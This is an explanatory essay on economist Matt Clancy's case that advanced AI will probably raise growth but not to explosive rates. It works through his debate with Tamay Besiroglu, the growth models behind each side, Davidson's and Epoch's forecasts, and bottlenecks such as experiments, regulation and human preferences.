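# Matt Clancy's case against explosive economic growth from AI

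## What Clancy doubts, and his model of partly automated invention

Matt Clancy is an economist who studies innovation. At the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), he leads the Abundance and Growth Fund, a $120 million fund for speeding up technological progress. He also writes New Things Under the Sun, a continually updated review of academic research on innovation. For several years he has argued with people who expect advanced AI to make the economy grow ten times faster than it does now. He expects AI to raise growth, but thinks it probably won't raise it that much.

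### The claim in dispute

*The Great Inflection?* is a written debate between Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, held in the spring of 2023 and published that June in the magazine Asterisk. Besiroglu was then a research scientist at MIT and associate director of the research group Epoch. The debate begins with his definition, under which growth is explosive if it runs at ten or more times the past century's annual rate for at least a decade. GDP per person grew roughly 2% a year over the twentieth century, so the threshold is about 20%. Ten years at that rate would make people about six times richer and fit some ninety years of ordinary progress into a decade. Clancy remarks that ninety years was enough to get from covered wagons to rocket ships.

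The debate assumes AI systems that can do most or all of the tasks people do now, including running companies, designing and running experiments, and directing films. Besiroglu put the odds of such systems arriving this century at about 80%, and gave explosive growth a 65% chance if they do. Clancy, on the same condition, gave it 10% to 20%, "depending on how I'm feeling", with most of that probability near the low end of explosive. Much of their disagreement comes from the phrase "most or all", because in the model Clancy relies on, an economy that has automated most tasks behaves quite differently from one that has automated all of them.

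Clancy repeated the 10% to 20% estimate in a later podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, and called it a "weird middle ground" between the enthusiasts and the real sceptics. He does not appear to have given a newer number, but he is still unpersuaded. *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?*, published in Asterisk in August 2026, is by a self-described sceptic who took part in the 2023 dialogue, which can only mean Clancy. He writes there that the two camps are having the same debate with the same arguments, and that neither persuades the other because the arguments on both sides are weak.

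Clancy's main evidence is a 2022 forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 80 AI experts how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster answered 5% and the median AI expert 25%. Participants then read each other's reasoning and were rewarded for predicting the other group's answers. The superforecasters' median fell to 2.5%, while the experts' stayed at 25%. These figures can't be compared directly with Clancy's own estimate, because he was asked about a whole decade of 20% annual growth and was told to assume that the AI would exist.

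Growth below 20% a year could still be dramatic. In the interview, Clancy said that even 5% would strike him as "crazy", and his other work explains why. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, he estimates that raising American growth per person from 2% to 2.1% for one year is worth about $1.2 trillion in extra income and health. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) take a similar view in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. They offer 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years, call that "already" massive, and think anything above 10% extremely unlikely in that time. The AI company Anthropic has published scenarios of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year, which it labels "modest", "substantial" and "extreme" (Bennett School of Public Policy, *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’*, 2026). Even the extreme scenario falls short of the 20% that Clancy and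 Besiroglu debated. So a person can expect AI to remake the economy and still side with Clancy in that debate. Clancy has said that he would find 10% much easier to believe than 20%.

### Why standard growth models imply an explosion

Besiroglu could reach his 65% with ordinary growth models. These often yield explosive growth by default once AI can replace people on most or all tasks, as Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* points out in reviewing the arguments. This happens because any number of people can use the same idea at once, such as the chain rule in calculus, whereas people in a building each get less space as more crowd in. The economist Paul Romer made this property of ideas central to growth theory. If a country doubles its workers and its machines, it can copy every factory and double its output with no new ideas. But it also has twice as many people thinking up new ideas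 that everyone can use, so output more than doubles.

If the extra output then supports a larger population, which has more ideas, growth speeds up. Besiroglu thinks this feedback loop operated for most of human history. It stopped because people can only have so many children and, as Clancy notes, family size no longer depends much on how rich the economy is. Machines that can do research would restore the loop, since a richer economy can build more of them.

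The usual way to write this down is the semi-endogenous growth model, in which growth comes from new ideas, ideas get harder to find, and steady growth therefore needs ever more research effort. Let A be the stock of ideas, R the amount of research effort and g the growth rate of A. Then, leaving out a constant,

g = R^λ · A^(−φ)

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and φ measures how quickly research gets harder as ideas pile up.

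Suppose people do all the research and their number grows at a rate n. Then R^λ grows at the rate λn, while the difficulty term A^φ grows at the rate φg. Growth is steady when these two rates are equal, at g = λn/φ, and it tends to return to that level. If ideas arrive faster, the difficulty of finding new ones rises faster than R^λ, and progress slows.

If robots do the research and their number rises in proportion to A, we can replace R with A, and the equation becomes g = A^(λ−φ). If λ is larger than φ, every advance raises the growth rate, so growth accelerates without limit. If λ is smaller than φ, the rising difficulty of research outweighs the extra robots, and growth fades.

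Clancy makes the same argument without equations. Clancy, in *What if we could automate invention?*, an essay that predates the debate, measures technology by the energy a civilisation can harness, so that one step of progress is a tenfold increase. Everyone in his imaginary world is a full-time inventor. The population grows by 0.7% a year, which doubles it in a century, and each step takes twice as many inventor-years as the one before. Twice the difficulty meets twice the inventors, and the world climbs one step per century for ever. (In the notation above, λ is 1 and φ is about 0.3, and λn/φ comes to 2.3% a year, which is indeed a tenfold rise in a hundred years.)

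Then he assumes that robots do the inventing and that each step up lets the economy build ten times as many of them. Ten times as many inventors then work on a problem twice as hard, so each step takes a fifth as long as the last. If the most recent step took 100 years, the next takes 20, the one after that 4, and the one after that less than a year. All the steps still to come, however many there are, fit into 25 years. The exact numbers don't matter much. Growth would still accelerate with four times as many robots per step, though less sharply, but it would slow down with fewer than twice as many.

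Clancy doesn't take the 25 years literally, because a civilisation cannot spread across its galaxy faster than light, however advanced its robots are. That limit alone would stretch the last stage of growth from months to an immensely long time. He concludes that long-run growth depends more on what an economy does worst than on what it does best.

### Essential tasks

In the robot calculation, automation is all or nothing. To model partial automation, Clancy borrows from a 2019 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth". They divide innovation into a very large number of tasks. Some are scientific, such as searching the literature or collecting data, while others involve engineering or making and selling the product. Each task is essential, so innovation cannot advance until a person or machine does it, and extra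 work on other tasks cannot replace it. Clancy compares this to a class project in which nobody may leave until every pupil has finished.

Clancy supposes that machines take over these tasks gradually, each year automating 2.3% of the tasks people still do. After a century, people do about 10% of the original list. Growth is still not close to the runaway robot case, even though machines do nine tasks in ten. Following a single task that people still have to do shows why.

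That task gets twice as hard with every step of progress, and only people can work on it. The labour available for each remaining task grows by 3% a year: 0.7% from population growth and 2.3% from people who move over when machines take their tasks. At that rate labour doubles in about 23 years, so the world advances one step every 23 years, whether machines do 1% of the tasks or 99%.

In the equation, the automation rate a is added to the population growth rate n, so steady growth becomes λ(n + a)/φ. The formula doesn't include the share of tasks already automated. Automation still makes progress faster, even though progress doesn't keep accelerating. In Clancy's example, automation shortens each step from 100 years to 23, and each later step also takes 23 years. Progress could continue even with a shrinking population, provided that the automation rate exceeded the rate of population decline.

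Clancy made the same point in the Asterisk debate using an assembly line. If machines take over half the tasks at once and the people who used to do them sit idle, innovation does not speed up, because the other half takes as long as before. If those people retrain for the remaining tasks, the work takes half the time. In this model, almost all the benefit of automation comes from the people it frees rather than from the speed of the machines.

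Clancy takes two lessons from this. The first is that growth depends on how fast automation proceeds, not on how much has already been automated. He thinks this fits the computer age, when machines took over one research task after another while growth stayed steady or slowed. The second is that full automation is the one exception. Growth doesn't keep accelerating even at 99% automation, but once machines do everything, there is no human task left to wait for, and the economy switches to the runaway case.

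Clancy's result depends on two assumptions. One, which he openly acknowledges, is that tasks really are essential. If a laboratory could make the same discoveries with far fewer experiments and far more data analysis, robots that could only analyse data would be nearly as good as robots that could do everything. Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Clancy's result requires an elasticity below 1, where the scarce input limits output. He has not measured it, but thinks it is probably below 1 for a large subset of innovation tasks.

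Clancy's other assumption, that machines take over a fixed fraction of the *remaining* tasks each year, deserves more suspicion than he gives it. It implies that they never finish. He adopts it because it keeps the mathematics simple, and adds that in reality the rate would fluctuate and average out. But if engineers instead automated 1% of the *original* list each year, that would be 2% of the remaining tasks when half were left and 10% when a tenth were left. Growth would accelerate throughout, and the list would be empty after a century. Steady growth therefore requires the last tasks to be much harder to automate than the first. Clancy suspects that the final few percent will prove "both more important and more difficult than we expected", but his model assumes this pattern and cannot justify it.

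### Three routes to explosive growth

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Clancy used the model to work out what would have to happen for growth to become explosive, not to rule it out. In his example, an invention takes 1,000 tasks, 1,000 people each do one of them in a year, and every new invention takes 10% more effort than the last. If the workforce grows by 5% a year and machines take over another 5% of the tasks, each remaining task gets about 10% more labour, and inventions keep arriving once a year. He sees three possible ways for them to arrive ten times as fast.

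People could put far more effort into the automated tasks. Once a company has trained an AI model, it can run huge numbers of copies. Perhaps doing a thousand times as much work on theory would cut the human effort needed for testing and manufacturing to a tenth, so people would finish their part in a tenth of the time. This works only if the tasks can partly substitute for one another, which is why Clancy doubts it. He says chips have already enormously increased the work done on computable tasks without a large jump in growth.

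The share of tasks that machines can do could also surge. If AI took over 90% of the tasks at once, the people released could all move to the remaining 10%, which would then have ten times the labour and might go ten times as fast. The human tasks would still be the bottleneck, but everyone would be working on them. The speedup would be temporary, because people can make this move only once while inventions keep getting harder. Workers would also need retraining, since a scientist can't immediately become an entrepreneur. Clancy disagrees with Besiroglu and with Tom Davidson, a former colleague who has made the case for explosive growth, about how big the speedup would be and how long it would last.

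Or machines could do all 1,000 tasks. Clancy imagines that each time they invent a better robot factory, 20% more productive than the last. Each invention takes only 10% more effort than the one before, so the larger supply of robots finishes it sooner. If the first round takes a year, each later round takes about 92% as long as the previous one, and after roughly eleven years the pace is ten times what it was at the start. This is another case where λ is larger than φ, with less extreme numbers.

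These routes can reinforce each other. AI might get better at the work of automation itself, and the closer an economy came to full automation, the more valuable it would be to automate the rest. Clancy accepts that this could happen, but he thinks people who find it likely underrate frictions, meaning the many things besides a lack of intelligence that slow automation.

### The Baumol effect

The same logic applies to what people buy. Activities whose productivity rises slowly become relatively expensive and take a growing share of spending, which economists call the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. Suppose that 100 workers, all on the same wage, produce clothes and nursing, and that households want one garment for every hour of nursing. At first each worker can produce one unit of either, so 50 work in each trade. Then machines make the clothing workers ten times as productive. To keep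 the two in proportion, about 91 people now nurse and 9 make clothes. Households get 91 units of each instead of 50, and clothing falls from half of their spending to 9%. Another tenfold improvement in clothing would bring them to only 99 units of each, and further growth would then depend almost entirely on improving productivity in nursing.

Clancy uses this idea in the debate without naming it. He says some sectors may see explosive progress, but unless demand for what they make expands dramatically, they will "become cheap and no longer count for much of GDP". The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* names the idea and connects it to Clancy's essay and to the remark by Aghion, Jones and Jones that whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" may hold back growth. It gives the example of a laboratory where AI summarises all the papers,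 but people still have to pipette fluids into test tubes before anyone can write the next paper.

Besiroglu also relies on the Baumol effect but draws the opposite conclusion. If AI makes knowledge work cheap, it will shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did after mechanization, and manufacturing and construction will become relatively expensive. Investors will then see that they can profit from automating whatever is still holding growth back, and will pay to do it. Clancy agrees that they will try, but replies that they have had the same incentive for more than a century and growth has stayed at about 2%.

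## How much growth partial automation can bring: Clancy compared with Davidson and Epoch

When Clancy and Besiroglu debated the question, Besiroglu accepted that tasks only people can do would hold the economy back, but he objected that there would have to be a great many of them to prevent explosive growth. Even if AI could never do 25% of tasks, he said, automating the rest could raise output ten to a hundred times. Growth would then be explosive if the change took decades, so Clancy's argument requires it to take something like a century.

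### The ceiling on output

A production function that both sides can accept is enough to test this. (The calculation is an illustration, not one of Clancy's own.) Let s be the share of tasks that machines do, K the number of digital workers, L the number of human workers, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Output is

Y = [s^(1/σ) · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

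Digital workers spread evenly over the tasks machines can do, and people spread evenly over the rest. Anyone who loses a task to a machine immediately moves to another task. Before any automation, s is 0 and Y equals L.

When σ is below 1, the power (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the machine term shrinks as K grows. With unlimited digital workers it disappears, which leaves

Y = L · (1−s)^(−1/(1−σ))

Output cannot rise above this ceiling, however many machines are added. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives the same ceiling in different notation. The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of output before automation.

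| Share of tasks automated | σ near 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 6 |
| 75% | 4 | 8 | 16 | 34 |
| 90% | 10 | 32 | 100 | 345 |

Besiroglu's "one or two orders of magnitude" is therefore right if σ lies between about 0.4 and 0.7. If σ is close to 0, automating three-quarters of all tasks raises output at most fourfold.

An economy can get fairly close to the ceiling with a finite number of machines. At 75% automation and σ = 0.5, nine digital workers for each human would raise output eightfold, which is half the ceiling. But the world has about 3.6 billion human workers, so this would take about 32 billion digital workers. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all existing computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million of them.

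The economy's growth rate depends on how long the change takes. A sixteenfold rise means average growth of 32% a year over 10 years, 5.7% over 50 and 2.8% over 100. To average 20%, the rise must take no more than about 15 years. Besiroglu's "decades" is therefore too imprecise, because at σ = 0.5 even a 30-year rise averages less than 10% a year.

Growth wouldn't be even, though. Suppose machines take over 2.5% of the original tasks each year until they reach 75% after thirty years. With σ = 0.5 and plenty of digital workers, growth starts at about 5% a year and climbs to about 21%, because each year's automation removes a larger fraction of the remaining tasks. Growth exceeds 20% only in the final year, and the boom ends there if the last quarter of tasks can't be automated.

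Besiroglu replies that low substitutability would probably delay explosive growth rather than prevent it, since automating the last few tasks would release all the productivity they had been holding back. The equation supports this, because output at full automation is K whatever σ is. The less output rose when the earlier tasks were automated, the more it rises when the last ones are. But the argument assumes that machines eventually take over the last tasks, which Clancy doubts.

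### Davidson's 2021 report and Benjamin Jones's review

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, set a threshold of more than 30% annual growth in gross world product (the GDP of the whole world) at some point before 2100, which is higher than the threshold Clancy and Besiroglu later used. He argued partly from history, since world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. He also argued from growth models, which typically yield explosive growth if machines can substitute very effectively for people and automation proceeds fast enough. These are the two quantities in dispute, and at this stage Davidson was mostly working out what would follow if both were high.

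He gave at least a 10% chance to AI-driven explosive growth this century, and at least a 25% chance to a world economy that is doubling only about every fifty years by 2100.

Benjamin Jones, a co-author of the paper behind Clancy's model of innovation, reviewed the report and thought 30% growth very unlikely. He distrusted the argument from history because it depends on ratios. Going from 0.3% to 3% is a tenfold increase, but if ancient growth was really 0.03%, the increase was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. Jones said history does show that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to wrongly rule out 3% growth.

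They also disagreed about the ceiling. Jones said that if AI did half of all tasks and became infinitely productive at them, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson, taking σ to be 2/3, got a fourfold increase. Both figures are lower than the equation above would give. It gives an eightfold increase at σ = 2/3 and at least a doubling whatever σ is, because all the workers whose tasks are automated move to the other half. If they don't move, the result is Davidson's fourfold increase. Jones's 50% would also require some limit on workers moving. How easily people change jobs may therefore matter as much as σ does.

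Jones also made a point that is harder to include in the models, which is that automating a task doesn't guarantee that more machines will produce more of what people want. A self-driving car replaces the driver, but a second one won't get the passenger across town any sooner, and enough of them will cause a traffic jam. Faster travel requires a new invention. Davidson answered that large gains were possible without new inventions. Average world income was about $10,000, so if everybody lived like people who now consume $1 million a year, output would be a hundred times higher, and 18 years of 30% growth would be enough to reach that level. Jones replied that most countries already fail to use existing technology, often because of bad government, and that he had seen no argument that AI would fix this.

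By the end of the exchange, Jones had conceded a little. He still found sustained 30% growth extreme, but thought a limited period of it, perhaps a decade, was more plausible.

### How easily tasks substitute for one another

Erdil and Besiroglu take σ from a survey of estimates for the American economy, which range from 0.45 to 0.87. If 10% of tasks resist automation and σ is 0.5, output can rise a hundredfold. They concede that bottlenecks could plausibly prevent explosive growth if 25% of tasks resist and σ is about 1/3, but they consider both values pessimistic.

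They count growth as explosive if world output in any one year exceeds its previous peak by 30%, whereas Clancy and Besiroglu required about 20% a year sustained for ten years. In the pessimistic case, output can rise eightfold. If that rise were spread evenly over ten years, growth would be about 23% a year, which fails the 30% test but meets Clancy and Besiroglu's, so Clancy would lose the argument.

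The range for σ is less reliable than it looks because it comes from studies of how easily capital replaces labour. In the equation, σ measures how far extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. When wages rise, a factory might easily replace a welder with a robot, yet be unable to make up for missing welds with more paint. A value of 1/3 or lower could therefore well be right. Clancy's own guess, that σ is below 1 for many of the tasks in innovation, isn't based on better measurements.

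Erdil and Besiroglu call partial automation the least robust of their three arguments, and their conclusion doesn't depend on it. The other two concern AI that can replace people almost everywhere. In one, more output leads to more ideas, which raise output further. In the other, the economy grows without new ideas, just by building more digital workers. If each produces as much as an average American and its hardware costs about $15,000, an economy that invests 20% of its output can grow by more than 30% a year this way. That estimate leaves out the cost of robots and depends on how much computation a human brain performs. If the brain performs ten times as much as they assume, the result doesn't hold at 2023 prices, though chips keep getting cheaper.

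Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth this century at roughly even if AI can do nearly everything, and they call any estimate under 20% "unreasonably low". Most of Clancy's range of 10% to 20% is below that threshold. But Clancy and Besiroglu were discussing AI that does "most or all" tasks, and the case for explosive growth from AI that does only "most" tasks relies mainly on the argument Erdil and Besiroglu trust least.

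### How fast machines might take over

In a later report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He guesses that the second system needs 10,000 times as much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) as the first. He expects effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year by then, partly because AI will be doing some of the research. His median estimate for the transition is about three years, with a 40% chance that it takes more than five. He explains his main conclusions in a separate post, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*.

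That is how long it takes AI to become *able* to do the work. Davidson expects AI to take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%. He expects delays because new technologies normally spread slowly, workers and organisations facing replacement will resist, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions. Clancy worries about the same frictions but thinks they will last much longer.

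If automation took only ten years, σ would be almost irrelevant. Raising the automated share of tasks from 20% to 95% cuts the share left to people from 80% to 5%, so each remaining task gets sixteen times the labour. Even with σ near 0, that permits growth of 32% a year. But if only half of the economy's tasks are cognitive and machines can't do the physical half, the share left to people falls only from 90% to about 52%. Growth over the decade is then about 5.5% a year with σ near 0, or 11% with σ = 0.5, so even Davidson's timetable doesn't produce an explosion without capable robots.

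Epoch's GATE model (*GATE*, 2025) combines speed and substitutability in one simulation. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks and supports more digital workers. The economy then reinvests part of the extra output in AI. By default, σ is about 0.61, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start, and people move freely between jobs. The model also includes ordinary capital such as buildings and equipment. With the default settings, a sixteenfold increase in labour would raise output only about sixfold until this capital caught up, and expanding it quickly is expensive.

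According to the announcement of Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025), growth during automation is still 2 to 20 times the recent 3% a year. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do just 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30% when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of them. They were surprised by how early this happens and concluded that people overrate the Baumol effect.

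That doesn't follow.

With 30% of tasks automated and σ at 0.61, output can reach only about two and a half times its starting level, so 20% growth at that point can't last without further automation. The early surge therefore mostly reflects how quickly the simulated economy automates, which is the least realistic part of the model. In the default run, the optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output, when the largest announced project was $500 billion. In the same run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely.

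They also tried a more pessimistic version, in which AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and nobody who loses a task to AI can move to another. Growth is then 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, which is far above normal, but it becomes explosive only around full automation. This version is more useful for judging Clancy's position, and it gives him some support. Every version assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate any task. GATE also leaves out regulation, shortages of training data and the need for robots, all of which would slow growth, and technological progress outside AI, which would speed it up.

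### Research and the rest of the economy

Clancy's model is about invention, but AI could also bring growth by automating ordinary jobs. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that an AI that could do ordinary jobs would add far more to output than one that could only do science. They estimate that formal research, private and public, accounted for only about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9% annual growth in American labour productivity since 1988. The country also spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

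They also doubt that AI will automate science first. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of the 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job, and for only one of the five most important. The other tasks involve work such as preparing tissue samples and running studies. Their view here is close to Clancy's, and they share his evidence that automating parts of research, such as much of the programming, has not sharply accelerated science.

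Erdil and Besiroglu's route to explosive growth still needs machines that can do most physical and organisational work, and perhaps research too. They admit that if AI can't speed up research much, explosive growth in income per person will be significantly harder to achieve, since more workers using the same technology mainly produce more of the same things.

AI research might be an exception. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who could then improve the algorithms again. Erdil and Barnett give this loop about an even chance of producing ever-faster progress if it needs only researchers' effort. They doubt that it does, because experiments also need computing power, so progress would eventually require more chips. If effort and computing power substitute for each other no better than labour and capital do in American manufacturing, where one estimate of σ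 is 0.7, the loop would stall before efficiency had risen tenfold. They know of no good estimate of σ for AI research itself.

Davidson expects AI to speed up its own development well before it can do everything. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he guesses that by the time AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it will have automated 20% to 40% of those in AI research, making progress there 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. Clancy's model gives nearly the same figures. If machines took over 20% of essential tasks and people moved to the rest, each remaining task would get 25% more labour, and at 40% it would get 67% more. Clancy and Davidson disagree about what happens next. Davidson thinks that if AI automates all of AI research this century, there is a 70% chance that going from 20% to all of it will take less than ten years.

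### What GDP would record

Because of the Baumol effect, explosive growth in some industries might barely raise GDP. Statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending, so if an industry makes up 1% of spending and doubles its output, GDP rises by about 1%. If its price then collapses and people don't buy much more, its share of spending shrinks and the next doubling adds even less.

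Erdil and Besiroglu show that this need not be a measurement error. If people's satisfaction depends on goods in the same way that output depends on tasks in the equation above, real GDP rises exactly in step with satisfaction. For example, a hundredth film a week is worth little to someone with no time to watch it. Erdil and Besiroglu also cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014.

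Erdil and Besiroglu point out that energy use, chip production or military strength could grow explosively while GDP did not. Clancy could then be right about GDP in his debate with Besiroglu even though the world had changed radically.

### Using models outside their data

Clancy's last objection applies to all of these calculations. Economists have to simplify, and they try to do so in ways that don't affect the answer in the situations they are studying. The further they take a model from those situations, the more likely it is that one of the simplifications matters. Clancy trusts the models' prediction that AI will raise growth, but not their estimates of how much. GATE's $25 trillion illustrates his worry, since its designers chose reasonable values for each part and still got an absurd figure for the first year.

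He connects this to his doubts about AI. If reasoning were powerful enough to forecast a transformed economy, he says, a machine with far more of it could probably bring one about, but if it isn't, such a machine may achieve less than people expect. However, forecasting and inventing are different skills, and the people who built the first steam engines didn't need to foresee the industrial revolution.

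The objection also weakens Clancy's own model. Nobody has observed an economy with 99% of its tasks automated, so his claim that it would grow steadily is as much an extrapolation as Besiroglu's claim that its growth would explode. Distrusting the models is a reason to be less sure of any forecast, including one of moderate growth.

Besiroglu replied to Clancy that growth sped up enormously after the invention of farming and again after the industrial revolution, so people should take the possibility of another acceleration of that size seriously even without watertight models. He accepted that many obstacles could get in the way and that great confidence in an explosion would be a mistake. He thought a reasonable person could put the chance of explosive growth, given advanced AI, anywhere from 25% to 75%.

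## Experiments, data, regulation and human preferences as limits on speed

In Clancy's model, growth depends on how fast machines take over tasks. His best guess is that "a billion little bottlenecks" will keep automation slow. He gave a long list of them in the debate with Besiroglu and suspected he had missed many more, because outsiders rarely see the details that matter in an industry. He doesn't think any one of them alone could prevent explosive growth.

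### Waiting for experiments

Some work takes time however clever the worker is. Crops need a season to grow. Researchers alternate between theorising and testing, and each test may mean waiting for a disease to progress or for engineers to build a rocket and destroy it. If a project alternates between one month of thinking and eleven months of testing, infinitely fast thinking saves only one month in twelve.

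Besiroglu expects AI to shorten the wait for experimental results. If the world put a thousand times more thought into research, he says, people would design experiments that yield more information, replace some of them with simulations, and run many at once. A company could launch a hundred rockets together instead of launching one a year and learning from each explosion. That might waste rockets, but a much richer economy could afford it.

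Running experiments at the same time wastes more of them when each depends on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a problem takes ten yes-or-no experiments in sequence, with each result determining which to run next. To finish in one round, researchers would have to run every experiment that might come up, which is 1 + 2 + 4 and so on up to 512, or 1,023 in all. A tenfold speedup therefore takes about a hundred times as many experiments. If the task is instead to pick the best of 1,000 known compounds, no test has to wait for another, so running them all at once wastes none.

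Simulation works best where people already understand the physics, and Besiroglu's examples include cars, rockets and chips. Cells are harder to simulate. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, notes that biologists can't tell whether a plant gene will make a working protein in a bacterium without trying it. Building a simulated cell will take many real experiments. McCarty also thinks laboratories could cut some of the waiting by using bacteria that grow faster. *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, divides about every 20 minutes, but a species from a salt marsh divides every 9.4 minutes.

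Reorganising a laboratory can help even more. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, describes a start-up called Capable, which says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. It built its own animal facility, got its procedures approved in advance and kept vets on standby. Blekhman counts this against the AI enthusiasts, since the speedup didn't come from the AI. But Besiroglu predicted that companies would find what was slowing them down and spend money on fixing it, as Capable did.

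### Learning on the job

Programs mastered chess and Go by playing huge numbers of games against themselves, which works because a computer can simulate the game perfectly. Clancy points out that nobody has a good enough simulation of the physical world, so an AI has to learn by trying things there. Many jobs also leave little written data to learn from. Even with a robot body, an AI might have to learn a job at the speed of a human apprentice. Workers who see AI taking jobs might refuse to share the data it needs.

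Besiroglu doesn't directly address the apprentice example, though he says that simply adding computing power produces models that do many tasks well "straight out of the box". A better reply is that companies can copy a trained model, as Clancy told 80,000 Hours. Every human electrician needs an apprenticeship, but only one machine would have to be trained before its skills could be copied to the rest. Robots could also learn all the trades at once and pool what they learn. The need for training therefore seems more likely to cause a delay of some years than of many decades, unless jobs keep changing or depend heavily on local knowledge.

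Copying also weakens a boycott, because an AI company needs only a few willing workers in each trade. Withholding data would work only where a union or profession could get nearly all its members to take part.

### Regulation

Clancy's examples of regulation are mostly American. Carmakers usually have to sell through dealers, builders need planning permission and environmental reviews, and drug companies must run clinical trials for the Food and Drug Administration. Autonomous aircraft need clearance from the aviation regulator, and people need a licence to work in law, medicine, plumbing or cosmetology. He expects governments to adapt these rules to advanced AI eventually, but only through the "slow and messy world of democratic policymaking".

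Besiroglu replies that restrictions on AI will be hard to enforce, because the cost of training a given system falls by about 60% a year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $10,000 after ten years, and a government that wanted to stop such runs would need to watch almost everybody. This is a good argument about limits on *building* AI, but most of Clancy's examples are limits on *using* it, which can be easier to enforce because activities such as putting up a block of flats are hard to hide.

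Besiroglu accepts that regulation has arguably slowed nuclear energy and human genetic modification. But he also argues that AI could raise output by orders of magnitude, which would create far stronger pressure to remove the rules or get around them. If human labour loses most of its value and AI can suppress protests, he adds, the people who profit from AI may end up shaping the rules. He admits that it is hard to be confident either way.

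Clancy answers that this argument assumes AI will have the economic power that is in dispute. If bottlenecks keep AI from producing much, there won't be much money behind deregulation. He is right that the rules apply before AI produces that wealth, but a boom in lightly regulated industries could still pay for a campaign to deregulate the others.

Large gains don't automatically remove rules. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, points out that London is short of homes although people have known how to build them for centuries. Established companies also often prefer the status quo. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the American think tank EIG, cites research finding that market leaders are much more likely than other firms to have political connections and much less likely to innovate.

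Australia, however, has better rules for early drug trials, most of which can start once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that this gets drugs to the first patients about twice as fast as in the United States, where the FDA also reviews the trial plans. The FDA has plans for AI, but Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among the agency's leaders has made it uncertain how quickly those plans will proceed.

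### Scarce materials

Clancy tentatively suggests that rare earth metals might hold back some industries. Besiroglu replies that a resource can seriously limit growth only if the economy depends on it, even advanced technology would struggle to find a substitute, and a formidable effort would fail to raise the supply by, say, a factor of ten. He doesn't know whether rare earths meet these conditions, and Clancy offers no evidence that they do.

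A tenfold increase in supply is a reasonable standard because it would more than cover the sixfold rise in output from a decade of explosive growth, even if nobody learned to use the material more sparingly. But the test needs a deadline. A resource whose supply took thirty years to grow tenfold would count as harmless under Besiroglu's test and still prevent a decade of explosive growth. Even so, resource scarcity is the weakest item on Clancy's list.

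### Human performers and contests

Clancy thinks people will go on wanting human performers and teachers, and may insist on human judges and politicians. Many people paid a lot to see Taylor Swift in person, for example, even though they can stream all her songs. If automation takes a long time, people will be rich by the end of it and able to indulge such tastes. They may care less about a beautiful artificial island than about a place on the island where their friends live, and that island has limited room. Spending would then shift, through the Baumol effect, towards things that machines can't supply.

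Besiroglu doesn't answer this in the debate. One possible answer is that people will pay only so much extra for a human. Clancy says many people prefer to be taught in person "all else equal", but all else won't be equal if a human tutor costs a hundred times as much as a machine. Concerts are also a tiny part of the economy. The argument holds only if people feel the same way about large services such as education and health care, and still feel that way when the machines are better.

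Clancy also mentions contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If two companies fight over a patent and both use AI, they may write a thousand times as many legal arguments without getting a verdict any sooner. Rival advertisers and political parties could cancel each other out in the same way. By itself this only wastes AI labour, which would be cheap, but it slows growth when the contest delays something useful, such as a product that can't go on sale until the patent case ends.

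### Why small frictions might add up

Clancy's main reply to Besiroglu is that the frictions accumulate. Materials might matter in one industry, time in another and regulation in a third. Delays also add up within a single project. Under Amdahl's law, a rule used by engineers, speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part took. Blekhman applies the law to a research project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. Doing both a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

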